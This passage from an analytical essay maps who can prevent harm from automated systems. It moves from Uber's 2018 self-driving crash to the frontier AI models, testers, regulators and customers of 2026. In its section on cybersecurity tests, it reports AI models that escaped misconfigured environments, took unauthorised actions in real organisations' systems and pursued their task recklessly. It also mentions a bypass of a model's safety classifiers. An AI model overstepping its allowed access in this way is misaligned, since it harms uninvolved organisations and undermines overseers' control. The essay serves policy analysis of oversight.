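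- A new camera system sounded a chime if that person looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked in an emergency without waiting, even if it could only reduce the force of the impact.
- A new safety department, independent of the development teams, took over operational safety and training.

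These changes are explicit distal updates to both the car and its operators. They also confirm that much of what the table lists was feasible, at least for a company that had paused its tests and greatly reduced its speeds. ATG expected to finish a full safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, a competitor.

The authorities changed less. Pennsylvania, where ATG had also been testing, issued guidance in July 2018 that asked developers for a safety plan. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. The process was voluntary, but all six developers testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before approving a permit. Arizona set up a research institute for automated vehicles in October 2018 but added no requirements for tests with an operator on board, so in November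 2019 another company could still have tested there as ATG had.

NHTSA's new October 2018 guidance kept the safety reports voluntary. By the time of the NTSB's final report, 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator. The NTSB asked NHTSA, which was not obliged to comply, to make the reports compulsory and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied the following March.

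In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and Arizona put its rules for automated vehicles into a statute the same year. The reports give NHTSA feedback it lacked in 2018, but they arrive after someone may already have been hurt. Neither measure created the expert review of test plans that the NTSB had recommended. Anyone mapping a test in 2026 would need to check the current federal and Arizona rules before filling in those two rows.

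## The agents around a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is a useful example to map because several outside organisations acted on it within weeks and the dates are public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, and gave everyone else Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards.

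Frontier AI models can work for a long time without an operator. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, Claude models worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run, with no person taking a turn. If a model causes harm in those conditions, there may be nobody in the position of Uber's safety operator, and almost everyone who could have prevented the harm is a distal agent.

### How the map differs from a car's

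The late-braking car had one main hazard, but a general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts contracts. Each use can lead to different losses, which different people could prevent. This map covers only serious damage from a cyberattack that the model carries out or helps someone carry out. Anthropic's example of the worst case is a devastating attack on power grids or banks. A map for biological weapons would include different testers and probably different regulators.

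An analyst who drew the system's boundary around the model alone would treat Fable and Mythos as one system. Much of the difference between them comes from Fable's classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. The engineers who train these classifiers can change what Fable does without retraining the model.

Anthropic also replaces its models far more often than a carmaker replaces a car. When it compared Fable with its other models in June, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were available. By September it was testing Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A yearly review of the map would miss several models, so it makes more sense to redraw the map whenever a new release can do something dangerous that earlier ones couldn't.

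Only a few companies can provide computing power on the scale that a frontier model needs, whereas a carmaker can choose among many suppliers. The same companies therefore appear in several places on the map. Amazon, for example, is an investor, a cloud provider, a seller of the finished model and a tester.

### Design: data, money and computing power

The developer has the most influence at this phase because it chooses what the model learns from. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

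So the score rose by 48 points, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. Moonshot's choice cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. The rest presumably came from training that made the model better at software in general, which would be hard to remove from a product that Moonshot sells for coding. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that the figures came from a launch post and that nobody outside the company could check them until it published the model. Outsiders can now test the 81%, but they can't test the 90.5% unless Moonshot also shares a version trained with the missing material.

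Investors can refuse to fund the next model or attach conditions to their funding. Amazon is Anthropic's largest financial backer and main infrastructure provider, according to TheStreet (2026), so it could in principle apply pressure through money and computing power. But when Amazon's researchers found a problem with Fable in June, the company took it to the government.

Cloud companies and chip makers affect how large a model a developer can train and how soon. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for an operating loss, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That suggests its suppliers have considerable bargaining power. A chip maker could delay a training run by serving another customer first, but it normally has no say in what the developer trains on the chips. A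 cloud company that hosts the finished model also has some influence after release, because it can stop offering the model.

Voters became agents around frontier AI models on 3 November 2026, when they decided local ballot measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten US states that would restrict data centres in various ways, and voters sided against the centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

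These voters pass the inclusion test because they can block a site, which may delay computing power for future models. They can't change a model already running, and a company that loses in one town can try another. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results are poor evidence of what people want AI models to do. The voters may influence a system they weren't thinking about, as the car rental company did when it brought a ferry service to a standstill.

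### Evaluation: who tests the model

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

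Most of these testers can only supply evidence, so they would score 1 or 2 on the scale for distal updates. Their evidence also depends on what the developer lets them see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) explains that Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, and discusses what the company cut from the public version. Readers of the public version have to rely on METR's judgement of those cuts.

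#### The tests that reached the internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and got into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

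Anthropic and an outside firm, Irregular, set up the tests. Irregular built the environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection, which it attributes to a misunderstanding between them.

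Supervision was limited. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. In its July report, Anthropic accepts that either company could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that checking the connections beforehand would have helped. Uber's ATG made a similar mistake when it put cameras in its cars and then rarely looked at the footage.

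The incidents went unnoticed for months, but Anthropic responded within hours once it looked. The earliest incident happened in January and the next in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified the first three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

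Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task. If so, the fault goes beyond an open connection, and the relevant agents include whoever designed the training as well as those who built and supervised the tests, although Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in the training.

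The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for tests, and notes that the publication had earlier connected breaches at three AI companies to one vendor. That is a good reason to list Irregular as a separate stakeholder, since one supplier's mistake can affect several developers. But supplier mistakes can't fully explain the model's behaviour. In a separate test with no misconfiguration, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

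Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, state in the instructions what is out of bounds, and run a monitor that can end the test and alert a person. This request is an explicit distal update aimed at the testers. Most of what is publicly known about who did what comes from Anthropic, and Irregular has been conducting its own investigation.

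### Operation: who can change or stop a released model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force two models off the market.

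#### The June export controls

The chain began when Amazon researchers, testing Fable shortly after its launch, found a way to make it identify software weaknesses that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called before the next afternoon. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned launch, and that the government hadn't objected.

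The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 on Friday afternoon, Washington time. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9.58 that evening and an error at 9.59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

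The order affected so many people mainly because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. With such checks, Americans could have kept access to both models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included people needed to fix the problem.

Whether the danger justified the order is much less clear. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including one of Moonshot's, could find the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's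 thinking says the company at first dismissed the issue, while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve it.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. With the classifier, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let more than a hundred American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the following day. Fixing the problem and agreeing on the fix took 18 days, compared with less than five hours to withdraw the models.

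#### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

The Commission has moved slowly with these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026), some lawyers think a research exemption puts the tests outside the law's scope. If they are right, the Commission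 can act on a model once it is on sale, but not on the tests in which these incidents happened.

#### Business customers

A business that uses a hosted model can't alter it, but decides which accounts, files and tools the model can reach. These permissions are a large part of the conditions of use, and the business can change them in minutes. It can also keep a second supplier ready. Many customers seem to have been unprepared for the suspension in June, since Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Some of those customers use the models to find and repair software weaknesses, so the suspension may have slowed defenders as well as attackers.

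### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable in an evening because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and users send it requests without ever holding a copy. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released that model's weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

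Moonshot lost some control over the model that day. It can still withdraw the model from its own apps and publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies or make anyone install an update. Someone with a copy can also train it further, perhaps on the kind of material that Moonshot left out. Choosing the training data was therefore one of the last effective safety measures Moonshot could take, whereas Anthropic could train a new classifier after the complaint.

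After publication, agents who don't answer to Moonshot become more important. They include the companies that host copies of the model, the people who retrain those copies, and the maintainers of ordinary software, who can fix weaknesses before anyone uses a model to exploit them.

An order like the one in June would achieve little against copies already in circulation. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), Supreme Court rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights. It is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026)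 recommends building speech protections into any licensing system in case they do.

Publishing weights also has advantages for control. Outsiders can test the model without relying on the developer's account or asking permission. A customer running a published model on its own machines on 12 June would have kept it, whatever the Commerce Department or the developer decided. But these benefits don't help with the hazard on this map, because a model that nobody can withdraw also stays available to attackers. The people deciding whether to publish should therefore first have the strongest evidence about what the model can do.

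### Legal orders and public pressure

The Fable case allows an unusually direct comparison between a government request and a government order. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, administration officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Once the order came, Fable was off the market in less than five hours.

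Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI's managers had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the earlier order probably made the request more persuasive.

But legal measures don't always work quickly. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a legal and political fight that had been going on since February.

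Public pressure can work nearly as fast as an order. Anthropic launched Fable with hidden limits on its capabilities, and AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had backed down by 10 June, the day after the launch.

A much larger protest in November has had no such visible effect. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By 24 November, the Center had counted over 1,000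 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever, and the price rose 17% on the first day. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. The statement didn't stop the sale. The share price isn't a good measure of the statement's other effects, because many other things affect the price.

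The developers in June had some advantages over the signatories in November. The developers were customers, and they objected to one feature that Anthropic could easily remove. The signatories objected to the company's whole strategy, and Anthropic could lose its position in the industry by giving that strategy up. The statement may still prompt someone with more authority to act, as press coverage of Tesla's games prompted a federal investigation. Less than three weeks is too short to rule that out.

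### Whether government influence is adequate

The administration presents its approach as light-touch. In the June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and refuses to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". The withdrawal of Fable ten days later persuaded critics with very different politics that the government had created a licensing system anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement involuntary in practice.

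If that is correct, a developer's Shapley–Shubik index for releasing its own model has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and the administration has the other half.

#### The case that it is excessive

The James Madison Institute warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that while the first might serve the public, later ones could restrict speech. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on release could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 but said this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

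Anthropic's objection is narrower. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress takes a similar position. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

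#### The case that it is inadequate

After a panel discussion of the summer's containment failures, LawAI published a comment from Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its work on US law and policy. He said voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits the executive order for a government benchmark that could measure when a model has become dangerous, but criticises it for ruling out the mandatory regime that could use such a benchmark.

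Both complaints can be right, because they mostly concern different phases. Influence over releases may be excessive while influence over testing is too weak. The government showed in June that it could stop a release within hours. But the four Anthropic incidents happened in tests before release, and one went unnoticed from January until August. Restricting who may use a finished model does not fix a badly sealed test.

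#### The case that nobody can tell

The administration reportedly finalised its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether companies that sign up may still share models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two shouldn't count as independent opinions. But others had made similar complaints. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". When the June episode ended, it wasn't immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

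Secrecy has some justification, since publishing exactly how the government tests for hacking ability could help people evade the tests, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know which models are covered or how a company can appeal. The lack of published rules also makes it more likely that government limits never reach the company in a form it can apply, a failure Barrett and colleagues describe. On the evidence available, the claim that the system is too opaque to assess is the strongest of the three, because outsiders can't tell whether the threshold for blocking a model is too high or too low without knowing what it is.

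### Agents whose capacity outsiders can't judge

Many of the agents on the map are opaque, so the table shows whether someone without inside access could assess each agent's capacity. The speeds are measured from the events of 2026 where possible and are otherwise the author's estimates.

| Agent | What it can change | How fast | Can outsiders judge its capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with a hosted model | Training, safeguards, access | Hours to withdraw, about two weeks for a new classifier | Partly: withdrawals are public, but training is not |
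| Moonshot, with published weights | Training data and whether to publish | Only before publication | Partly: anyone can test the published model, but not the version before the removal |
| Investors | Money and its conditions | Months | **No:** the agreements are mostly private |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power, hosting | Hours to stop hosting, months to affect training | **No:** nobody outside knows what the contracts allow |
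| Voters | Where companies can build data centres | Years | Yes: ballots and results are public |
| Private testers | Evidence before release | Weeks | **No:** access terms and most records are confidential |
| Government testers | Evidence before release | Weeks | **No:** most results are secret |
| US Commerce Department | Who may use a hosted model | Hours | Partly: it has shown its power, but not its criteria |
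| European Commission | Access to the European market, fines | Months so far | Not yet: it hasn't tested its strongest powers |
| Business customers | Their own permissions, their choice of supplier | Minutes to days | Partly: complaints are public, but settings are not |

An outsider could easily underestimate the investors' influence. Until June, anyone assessing Amazon's influence would have looked at its money and data centres, and would probably have missed its ability to get senior officials on the phone, which no contract would have shown. Other large companies around a developer might have the same ability, but outsiders would see evidence of it only during an occasional crisis.

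The government testers' role is also hard to assess. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But this is the developer's summary of their opinion, and without the results, an outsider can't tell whether the researchers could have found a serious flaw or whether they depended on the developer's knowledge, as the FAA did on Boeing's. It would help if the Center published its own short statement of what it tested, for how long and with what access, even if it kept the methods secret.

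Private testers could become easier to judge, since developers can agree to let them talk about their work. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four test incidents. METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension, so Anthropic has some control over how long the investigation lasts.
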